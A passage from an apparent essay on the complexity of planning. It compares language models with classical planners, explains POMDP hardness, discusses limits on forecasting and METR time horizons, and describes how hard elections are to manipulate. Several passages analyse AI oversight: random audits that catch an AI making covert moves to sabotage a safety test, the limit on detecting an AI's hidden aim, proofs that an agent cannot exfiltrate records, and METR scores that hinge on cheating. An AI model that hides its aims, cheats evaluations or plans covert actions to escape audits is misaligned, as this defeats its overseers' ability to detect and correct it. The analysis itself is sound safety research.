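A finer analysis explains part of the gap between theory and practice. When the host could drop at most ten feuding guests, the search grew exponentially only with the number dropped. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (Bäckström, Chen and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to the length of the plan. If only one action can bring about any given change, the time needed grows exponentially with the plan's length but not with the size of the task description. Bäckström, Chen and colleagues suggest that many successful applications of planning are "almost tractable" in this way, and that existing planners exploit this even though nobody designed them to.

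### Pretending that nothing gets undone

Blind search has too many states to visit, so a planner needs an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. One of the most successful ways to estimate this is to pretend that actions have no negative effects. Suppose a truck in Paris must fetch a parcel from London. In the simplified world, driving to London puts the truck there without removing it from Paris, so it can load the parcel in London and unload it in Paris without driving back. This plan takes three steps instead of the four needed in reality.

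Facts only accumulate in the simplified world, so no action can prevent a later one. A planner can apply every available action, see which new ones become possible, and repeat until nothing changes. With *n* facts, this takes at most *n* rounds. Finding the shortest simplified plan is still NP-hard, so planners find a reasonably short one and use its length as the estimate. They then explore the most promising states first.

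The estimate goes wrong when it matters what an action uses up. A traveller with enough money for one ticket could buy every ticket on sale in the simplified world, because paying never reduces the traveller's money. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately created this problem in a domain about setting up mobile-phone applications. They added an action that achieves in one step what normally takes several, but permanently destroys another necessary fact. The action looks like a shortcut with no drawback to a planner that ignores negative effects.

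### Language models overtake the classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave large language models and specialised planning programs the same tasks. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks included arranging blocks (Blocksworld), running a lift, pushing boxes through a maze and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks.

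Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not use tools. A separate program, VAL, then carried out each plan step by step and rejected any that broke a rule or missed the goal. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the test with the name of every object, fact and action replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it stops a language model from drawing on what it has learned about trucks and blocks.

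| Solver | Solved out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner, but the model clearly plans about as well as the competition winners. Some of its plans had hundreds of steps, and GPT-5 produced a correct plan of 1,729 steps for the lift.

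Gemini's reasoning shows that it often guessed which domain the random names stood for. For example, it recognised the boxes in the maze from the structure of the rules, so it may have been remembering similar tasks from its training. However, it never identified four of the eight domains, and in those it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names, the same drop as in the four it did recognise.

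Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the planetary rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using the stronger of the two in each domain would have solved at least 279 tasks. An AI agent that can run ordinary software could do this, because classical planners are free to download.

The classical planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. According to Corrêa and colleagues, language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Their test accepted any valid plan, and they judge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest.

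### How close to the shortest plan

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the piles, which usually wastes moves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports much better plans from a slightly older model. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for 16 of 33 Blocksworld tasks, in which the piles grew in number and height. LAMA solved only seven, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none.

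Part of this comes from the set-up. The classical planners had 60 seconds per task, and the tasks contained no deadlocks. Each pile held at most one block named in the goal, so the shortest plan was to uncover those blocks and stack them, and a simple formula gave its length. The model's reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's length, at about 47 tokens per step, which suggests that it was following a direct procedure. Bohnet and colleagues then put two goal blocks in each pile. Gemini solved 18 of 50 such tasks, compared with LAMA's ten, but only five of its plans were the shortest possible. The experiment therefore shows that the model can find an efficient method and follow it for long stretches, but it provides little evidence about the NP-hard version of Blocksworld.

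Newer models show the same contrast on sliding puzzles, in which numbered tiles move into a single gap. When the board can be any size, finding a solution is easy but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. Cheng and Ling (2026) tested seven models on 320 4-by-4 boards in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*. Some boards had blocked squares, and the shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves. Each model had three attempts at every board and had to write out the whole solution without tools.

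| Model | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 26.7% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 24.0% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.5% | 0% |

Astra used about eight moves too many on average. On separate boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, it still solved every one but used 71 moves too many, more than doubling the length of the solution. Cheng and Ling also chose boards that are easy for a search program, because each has a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. Richard Korf's program could already find shortest solutions to random 4-by-4 boards in 1985. The models' extra moves are a weakness of planning without tools, which an agent that can write and run a search program can avoid.

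### What sceptics measured and what they inferred

From 2022 to 2024, a series of studies concluded that language models cannot plan. Their measurements were sound. Many used PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, and the models of the time failed most of these tasks. As late as 2025, Goebel and Zips found in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* that the two best of nine models solved 63.4% of 93 tasks, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two.

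Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in those results. Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model, averages about 97% on four PlanBench domains without help, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). But *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still states that standard models reliably fail on problems with more than a few blocks, citing work from 2023 and 2024.

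Subbarao Kambhampati, a prominent sceptic, also argued from complexity that a language model cannot be working out the answer to a hard question, because it uses the same computation on each token whether the question is trivial or undecidable. This is a good argument about a model that has to answer at once, but a model that writes out its reasoning first can use more computation on harder tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so when Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

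Bylander's theorem cannot explain the early failures. It applies equally to LAMA, which solved many tasks in the benchmark where GPT-3.5 solved none. It also concerns what happens as tasks grow without limit, so it implies nothing about a task with five blocks.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested small open models on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the answers about whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but barely improved the answers about whether a fact or action is reachable at all. The first kind of question can be answered by checking the current state, while the second is Bylander's problem. The results fit the theorem, but this may be a coincidence, because the models had at most 27 billion parameters and the tasks were of limited size. Testing the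 strongest models on the same questions would help to settle whether it is.

### Proving that no plan exists

Checking a given plan is easy when everything is known, as VAL shows. An overseer often has the harder task of determining whether *any* sequence of permitted actions leads to a forbidden state. This is Bylander's problem with the forbidden state as the goal, and the overseer hopes the answer is no. PSPACE-completeness is therefore a bigger obstacle for the overseer, who must rule out every route, than for an AI that needs to find only one.

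Ignoring negative effects helps here too. Every real plan also works in the simplified world, so a forbidden state that is unreachable there must also be unreachable in reality. The overseer can establish this in at most *n* rounds. For example, if none of an agent's permitted actions opens an internet connection or leads to one, the overseer can use this check to prove that the agent cannot send customer records out over the internet.

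The check can also raise false alarms. Suppose the agent can connect to the internet, but connecting first erases the customer records from its memory and permanently cancels its access to them. The real system is safe, but in the simplified world the agent keeps the records and also gets the connection. An overseer who sets the permissions can avoid this problem by giving records and connections to separate agents that cannot communicate, so that the quick check can confirm the system is safe. The guarantee covers only the actions listed in the description, so it does not apply if an agent finds another one.

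## Long-horizon plans under uncertainty

People who run a company, a hospital ward or an election campaign lack the complete knowledge that classical planning assumes. They have to infer the current state from partial evidence, and some of their actions fail. Finding the best plan under these conditions takes far more computation, and even unlimited computation cannot supply facts that nobody has measured.

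### Acting on a belief

The standard model of such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of observations. One table gives the probability T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′. Another gives the probability O(*o* | *s*′) of observing *o* when the state is *s*′. Each step brings a reward, and the *horizon* is the number of steps. A *policy* is a rule that chooses each action based on all earlier actions and observations. The planner knows both tables and seeks a policy with the highest expected total reward.

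Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, mention the problem of when to feed a baby, whose hunger a parent can only guess at. Suppose a fed baby becomes hungry within half an hour with probability 20%, and a hungry baby stays hungry until someone feeds it. A hungry baby fusses 80% of the time and a fed one 20%. The parent's *belief* is a probability for each state, and after each action and observation it changes by the rule

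*b*′(*s*′) ∝ O(*o* | *s*′) × Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the old states *s* and the new probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

Just after a feed, the parent is certain that the baby isn't hungry. Half an hour later, before looking at the baby, the parent puts the probability of hunger at 20%. If the baby is fussing, the probability rises to 50%, because fussing with hunger and fussing without it were equally likely (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). If the baby is quiet, it falls to about 6%.

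Suppose the baby is fussing at the next check, another half-hour later. The probability that it is hungry is now 86% if it also fussed at the first check, but 57% if it was quiet then. A policy based only on the latest observation can therefore lead to the wrong action, because it treats these two cases the same.

If the parent could see hunger directly, the history wouldn't matter. An algorithm could work backwards from the last step and find the best policy in about *K*⁴ operations, where *K* is the largest of the numbers of states, actions and steps. With hidden states, the planner has to allow for every history. Two actions and two observations give 4²⁰, or about a trillion, histories over 20 steps. Planning with beliefs instead of histories has the same problem, because a belief about 1,000 states consists of 1,000 probabilities, and even a coarse grid of such beliefs is enormous.

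### How hard the best policy is to find

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. Polynomial memory is enough because a computer can explore the possible histories one at a time, reusing the same memory. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) that later work extended the hardness result to finding policies whose reward is within a fixed distance of the best possible.

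A simpler proof, of NP-hardness, shows where some of the difficulty comes from. One condition of a 3-SAT formula is chosen at random and hidden from the planner. The planner sets the variables one by one, observes nothing, and earns a reward of 1 if the settings meet the hidden condition. If the formula has a solution, using it always earns 1. If not, any settings break at least one of the *m* conditions, so no policy has an expected reward above 1 − 1/*m*. Computing the best expected reward therefore solves 3-SAT. Golowich and colleagues point out that the planner in this construction never gets any information about the hidden state, which is rarely true of a doctor or a general.

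Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy achieves a given value. This matters less for a planner that values rewards slightly less with each step. Suppose rewards are at most 1 and lose 1% of their value with every step. The total is then at most 100, and everything after step 1,000 adds at most 0.0043, so the planner can ignore it. If later rewards count in full, even approximating the best value is undecidable, unless the plan has a deadline, which makes the problem finite.

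Planning is harder for several agents who can't share what they see. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more such agents over a limited horizon is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems in which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in exponential time. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this planning problem, and this conclusion needs no unproved assumption.

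The reason is that the agents' choices depend on one another. Over five steps, with one of two possible observations between steps, an agent needs an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. If it has two actions to choose from, there are 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion. A single agent can avoid comparing them all by choosing the best action for each situation separately, starting from the last step. With two agents, there are 2⁶² pairs of policies. The best action for one agent depends on what the other will do after observations the first never sees, so neither can choose its actions one situation at a time.

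If the agents can share every observation immediately, the problem reduces to one with a single planner. Bernstein's theorem therefore has little bearing on copies of an AI that exchange messages freely. It matters more for copies that an overseer keeps apart, but even they may not need the best joint policy. A workable convention may be enough, as when two hikers agree beforehand to meet at the car if they lose each other.

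### When observations are informative

Golowich and colleagues looked for a condition that would make planning easier without restricting how the world changes. Their condition, *observability*, requires different beliefs to lead to noticeably different predictions about what the planner will see. For some γ > 0, the distance between the observations predicted by any two beliefs *b* and *b*′ must be at least γ times the distance between *b* and *b*′. In the example of the baby, γ is 0.6. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of 0.5.

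Under this condition, old information soon stops mattering. Suppose a babysitter arrives just after a feed without knowing about it, and starts with a 50% belief that the baby is hungry, while the parent starts with 0%. If the baby is quiet at the next four checks, the babysitter's belief is 9.1% and the parent's is 8.3%. A planner can therefore keep just the last *L* actions and observations, compute an approximate belief from them, and work backwards through all possible windows of that length.

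Golowich and colleagues proved that *L* needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a fixed γ and a fixed error, the running time is roughly *K*^(log *K*), where *K* now also covers the number of observations. This running time, called *quasipolynomial*, grows faster than any fixed power of *K* but much more slowly than an exponential. For *K* = 1,000, with logarithms in base 2, *K*^(log *K*) is about 10³⁰, while 2^*K* is about 10³⁰¹.

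This good news, like the bad news, is asymptotic. The proof guarantees only that a measure of the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step. With γ = 1/2, the window would have to cover more than ten trillion steps, and for any shorter plan the proof doesn't show that using a window improves on remembering everything. Short windows may work far better in practice, as they do in the baby example. The number of states, *K*, can also be enormous. A world with 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so even an algorithm polynomial in *K* could be far too slow there.

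Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. A POMDP is *ρ-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For the baby, guessing "hungry" whenever it fusses gives ρ = 0.8. Over enough steps, at least one recent guess is almost certainly right. Because there is no way to be sure which one, the planner tracks a probability for how long ago the last correct guess occurred. This again gives a quasipolynomial algorithm. A computer can find the best ρ efficiently, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

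Golowich and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matched their algorithm, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). They translated a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables into an observable POMDP whose size *K* is about 2^(*c*√*n*) for some constant *c*. Since (log *K*)² is proportional to *n*, a planner taking *K*^(log *K*) steps would solve the formula in exponential time. A planner whose exponent grew more slowly than log *K* would solve it in subexponential time, which ETH rules out.

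ETH was refuted in October 2026, so this is no longer a contradiction and the bound as stated has no support, though Dobson and colleagues repeated it in November. The translation is still valid, and most of the bound still holds under the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis. A polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(*C*√*n*) steps for some constant *C*, which is far faster than the new algorithms. Even a planner taking *K*^((log *K*)^0.99) steps would bring the exponent for 3-SAT down to about *n*^0.995, which would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The PSPACE-completeness of general POMDP planning never depended on ETH.

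### What more computing cannot supply

Observability can also fail completely. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an AI has a hidden aim, and the AI would give the same answers with the same probabilities either way. Then γ is 0, and the overseer's belief doesn't change, no matter how many answers the overseer reads or how much computing is used to analyse them. This is an information limit, and only a different kind of observation can remove it.

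Limited information also restricts how far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting state a million times more finely reduces the initial error by a factor of about 2²⁰, which extends the forecast by 20 doublings, or about 40 days. Measuring it a billion times more finely adds about 60 days. Once a computer can run the equations accurately, a faster one doesn't extend the forecast, because the remaining error comes from the measurements.

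Real weather is harder to predict than this, as Edward Lorenz argued in 1969, because small features change faster than large ones. An error in a pressure system hundreds of kilometres wide may take days to double, but an error in a single thundercloud takes an hour or less. Finer measurements confine the error to smaller scales, where it grows faster. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest measured scale extends the forecast by only 63% as much as the halving before. If the first halving adds 5 days, the next two add about 3.1 and 2.0, and the total from infinitely many halvings is only 13.5 days.

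Most estimates put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather outside the tropics at around two weeks, but that figure isn't certain. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from GraphCast, an AI weather model, by adjusting its starting conditions to fit the weather that followed. A real forecaster can't make that adjustment, and AI models may also understate how fast small errors grow.

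In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, argues that no intelligence, however great, can predict a pinball's path beyond 12 bounces. Each time the ball hits a round pin, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is about the size of a pin. Nobody can know the ball's starting position more precisely than an atom's width, so the thirteenth bounce is unpredictable. If parts of history resemble pinball in this way, a superintelligence can't foresee them either.

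### Whether long-term strategy favours an AI

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* that chaos and missing information limit how much extra computing can help with long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country. They expect AI to become far better than people at skills whose results show up quickly, such as writing code or finding a flaw in a program. They observe that chief executives tend to score above average on cognitive tests but not at the very top, where one might expect them to be if strategy rewarded intelligence without limit.

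Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has long-term aims of its own with people who have AI tools for short-term tasks. The people can use those tools to match the AI's coding and hacking. The AI's remaining advantage would be in strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect it to be small.

The argument from limits on prediction is much better than the one from NP-hardness, because it doesn't confuse the worst case with the typical one. But a planner that can't see 40 days ahead may still achieve its goal, because a policy in a POMDP responds to each new observation. If errors double every two days, a navigator who takes a new measurement and corrects course every two days never has to deal with more than twice the measurement error. Similarly, a child can keep a broom balanced on a palm by watching and moving, even though it would fall within a couple of seconds if the hand stayed still.

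An agent can also control a process instead of predicting it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it from rest, so they don't need to predict a dozen bounces. An agent can also make its surroundings easier to plan in. Golowich and colleagues note that a system's operator can often add better sensors, even if nobody can change how the system behaves. But control can still require prediction. Von Neumann hoped to control the weather, and nobody has managed it, because choosing the right intervention requires knowing what each one would do.

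A planner competing with others only needs to do better than they do, as in Aaronson's remark about imperfect heuristics. If two rivals make 1,000 separate decisions and one gets the better result 52% of the time, that rival has about an 89% chance of coming out ahead overall, even though neither could have predicted much about any single decision. Barak and Edelman can answer that the other side would have AI tools too, but this holds only if people can rely on the tools and decide quickly enough to keep up. People can't count on equal help from tools that are copies of the system they are competing with.

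Replanning works only when a failure leaves the planner able to try again. A company that launches a bad product can launch another, but an AI caught sabotaging a safety test by its overseer may not get a second chance. Overseers can take advantage of this by making it impossible for the AI to know which actions they will check. Suppose an overseer audits a random 10% of an AI's actions, choosing them only after the AI has acted. A plan that needs 20 covert actions then has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping every audit. Greater intelligence doesn't improve those odds, though an AI could look for a plan with fewer covert actions, or for actions that an auditor would misjudge.

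### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how AI agents do on longer tasks. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time, and the *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

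In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

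*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account of the results. By that account, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

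The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

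A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the same tasks faster. At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds half the time, and a long plan often needs higher reliability. If failures occurred at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take people about 35 minutes.

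METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the results, which matters most for the dispute over strategy. An agent writing software can run its program, read the error message and try again. Its observations are highly informative, and most of its mistakes are easy to undo. The measurements are therefore strong evidence that agents can replan through hundreds of steps, but weak evidence about strategy in settings where feedback is slow and ambiguous or where there are opponents.

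METR's newer open-ended tasks come somewhat closer to that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI gains most where feedback is quick, but they would look the same if AI were only a year or two behind on open-ended tasks.

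### AI forecasters against skilled people

Forecasting tournaments test foresight more directly, because the answers don't exist yet when the forecasters make their predictions. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly gives the same questions to AI bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

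| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, the team of ten professionals outscored the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still ranked individually above every bot. Most bots were much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

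Other contests gave similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled people on its benchmark, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

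A tournament can score only questions that resolve before it ends, so these results don't test forecasts about the next decade. They also don't show whether people and bots have reached the limit of what anyone could predict from the available information, or whether the bots are about to pull ahead. If Barak and Edelman's argument is right, the bots' lead should stay small. If bots began to beat professionals by a wide margin on questions about politics and economics years ahead, that would be strong evidence against their argument.

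To choose between actions, a planner also has to predict what would follow from each, but most tournament questions are only about what will happen. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested *conditional* questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AIs were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

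Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Rain is more likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't bring rain. To measure whether AIs can forecast what an action would cause, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times. Researchers can't rerun an election or a war, so a good score in Freeciv would still leave open how well an AI can judge the effects of its actions on real societies.

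Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. An overseer who relies on forecasts to decide when stronger safeguards are necessary could also underestimate how soon AI will advance.

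## Computational hardness as a defence against election manipulation

In the cases so far, the planner happened to face a hard problem in reaching its goal. Voting theorists have tried to create such problems on purpose. Since 1989 they have looked for ways of counting votes under which a voter might gain by lying but would find it too hard to work out which lie to tell. Their work tests quite directly whether computational hardness protects people from manipulation, and the protection has turned out to be weak.

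### Every reasonable voting rule rewards some lies

Three friends are choosing between three pubs, the Anchor, the Bell and the Crown. The pub with the most votes wins, and ties go to the first in alphabetical order. One friend votes for the Anchor and another for the Bell. The third likes the Crown best, then the Bell, then the Anchor. If the third friend votes honestly for the Crown, all three pubs tie and the Anchor wins. If she votes for the Bell, the Bell wins, so she does better by lying.

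Conitzer and Walsh begin *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* with an election of this form. In their field, *manipulation* means misstating one's preferences on a ballot to get a better result. It involves no fraud, and some people see nothing wrong with it. Conitzer and Walsh point out that it gives more influence to voters who know how others will vote, and that a widely liked candidate can lose merely because everyone expects the candidate's other supporters to vote for someone else.

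Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that changing the counting method can't eliminate strategic voting. Their theorem covers any rule that takes each voter's ranking of the candidates and names one winner. If at least three candidates can win and the result depends on more than one voter, then in at least one possible election some voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The theorem leaves open how common such elections are and how hard it is to find a false ranking that helps.

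### A rule that is easy to count and hard to exploit

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed using the second gap. They first showed that many common voting rules offer no protection against even a simple method of manipulation. A voter who knows all the other ballots ranks their favourite first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can be put there without beating the favourite. If no remaining candidate fits, no ballot can make the favourite win.

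This method fails for a rule that chess federations use, with small variations, to break ties. A candidate's *Copeland score* is the number of head-to-head contests won minus the number lost. If candidates tie on this score, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest combined Copeland score. Moving one rival above another on the ballot can change the combined scores of several other candidates, so a voter can't fill the places one at a time.

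Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete by translating a version of 3-SAT into an election. Each variable X becomes two candidates, "X" and "not X", who are tied head to head, so the manipulator's ballot decides between them. Ranking "not X" higher represents setting X to true. Each condition, such as "A or not B or C", becomes a candidate who has beaten the three candidates named in it. This candidate catches up with the manipulator's favourite only if all three beat their opposites. The favourite therefore wins outright exactly when the ballot makes at least one part of every condition true.

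The translation needs very large elections. A formula with 30 variables and 40 conditions becomes an election with 1,302 candidates and about 1.7 million voters. The manipulator still has only 2³⁰ (about a billion) relevant ballots to consider, which an ordinary computer can check.

In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that a much better-known rule, the *single transferable vote* (STV), is NP-hard to manipulate. STV repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots on to their next choices. Here too, the difficulty depends on the number of candidates. With five candidates there are 120 possible rankings, and a voter's computer can try them all. With 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm that avoids trying every ranking. Its running time grows as 1.62^m for *m* candidates, and 1.62²⁰ is only about 15,500.

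Theorists have found the same pattern for other voting rules. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) cites a proof that manipulating two of them, Schulze and ranked pairs, is *fixed-parameter tractable*. As in the example of the feuding guests, the computing time may grow very quickly with one feature of the instance, here the number of candidates, but it grows only polynomially with the number of voters.

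Hardness might matter more in elections where the voters are machines. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, gives the example of a search engine that combines the rankings of other search engines, with web pages as the candidates. But machine voters also have much more computing power than people to work out how to lie.

Bartholdi and colleagues wanted a voting rule that was "dependably hard to abuse", like a good cipher, but acknowledged that they had proved hardness only in the worst case. They also said that effective heuristics for manipulation would reduce the practical value of their proposal, and that it would be very interesting to find some.

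### Most opportunities are easy to find

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, found one that works for almost any rule. A group of manipulators who know the other ballots proceed as follows:

1. They fill in their own ballots arbitrarily and run the count. Suppose Al wins.
2. For each other candidate in turn, say Bea, they all rank Bea first and Al last, and run the count again.
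3. If the winner changes, they have found a second possible winner and can choose whichever they prefer.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this short program always succeeds under two conditions. First, there must be exactly two candidates whom the group could make win. Second, if the group can make Bea win at all, ranking Bea first and Al last must not make Al win. If 95% of the elections that a group could manipulate meet both conditions, the program succeeds in at least 95% of all manipulable elections, whatever the voting rule.

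We can expect the first condition to hold in large elections because the top two candidates rarely finish within a few votes of each other, and the top three do so much more rarely. Conitzer and Sandholm measured how often both conditions held in sets of 1,000 randomly generated manipulable elections. With three candidates and a mild tendency for voters to agree, the share meeting both conditions approached 100% for every common rule as the number of voters grew. When the ballots were completely random, the share still exceeded 70%. With five candidates, the share for STV did not approach 100%, but these figures are lower bounds, and the one for STV is especially conservative.

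Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, defined distributions of elections that concentrate on difficult instances and proved that a simple greedy algorithm still usually succeeds. Their result covers coalitions whose members' votes may carry different weights, under rules such as Borda, with a fixed number of candidates. They acknowledge that their choice of distribution is open to argument. The distributions may still miss the elections that are really hard, but nobody has shown that voters produce those.

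### How often a random lie pays

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) showed that with three candidates and random voter preferences, no reasonable voting rule can ensure that profitable lies almost never arise. Hardness plays no part in this case, because three candidates have only six rankings and the best lie is trivial to compute. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) made the result relevant to hardness by proving a version for four or more candidates, building on a 2008 version of the three-candidate proof.

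Their theorem concerns a rule for *n* voters and *q* ≥ 4 candidates that is *neutral*, meaning that it treats all candidates alike. Let ε be the smallest share of possible elections in which one would have to change the winner to turn the rule into one that depends on a single voter. Suppose each voter's true ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely and independent of the other voters' rankings. Then

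Pr[some voter can gain by lying] ≥ ε² / (10⁴ *n*³ *q*³⁰).

Blind guessing can also work. If a voter is picked at random and four neighbouring candidates in that voter's ranking are shuffled, the chance that this lie benefits the voter is at least ε² / (10⁹ *n*⁴ *q*³⁴).

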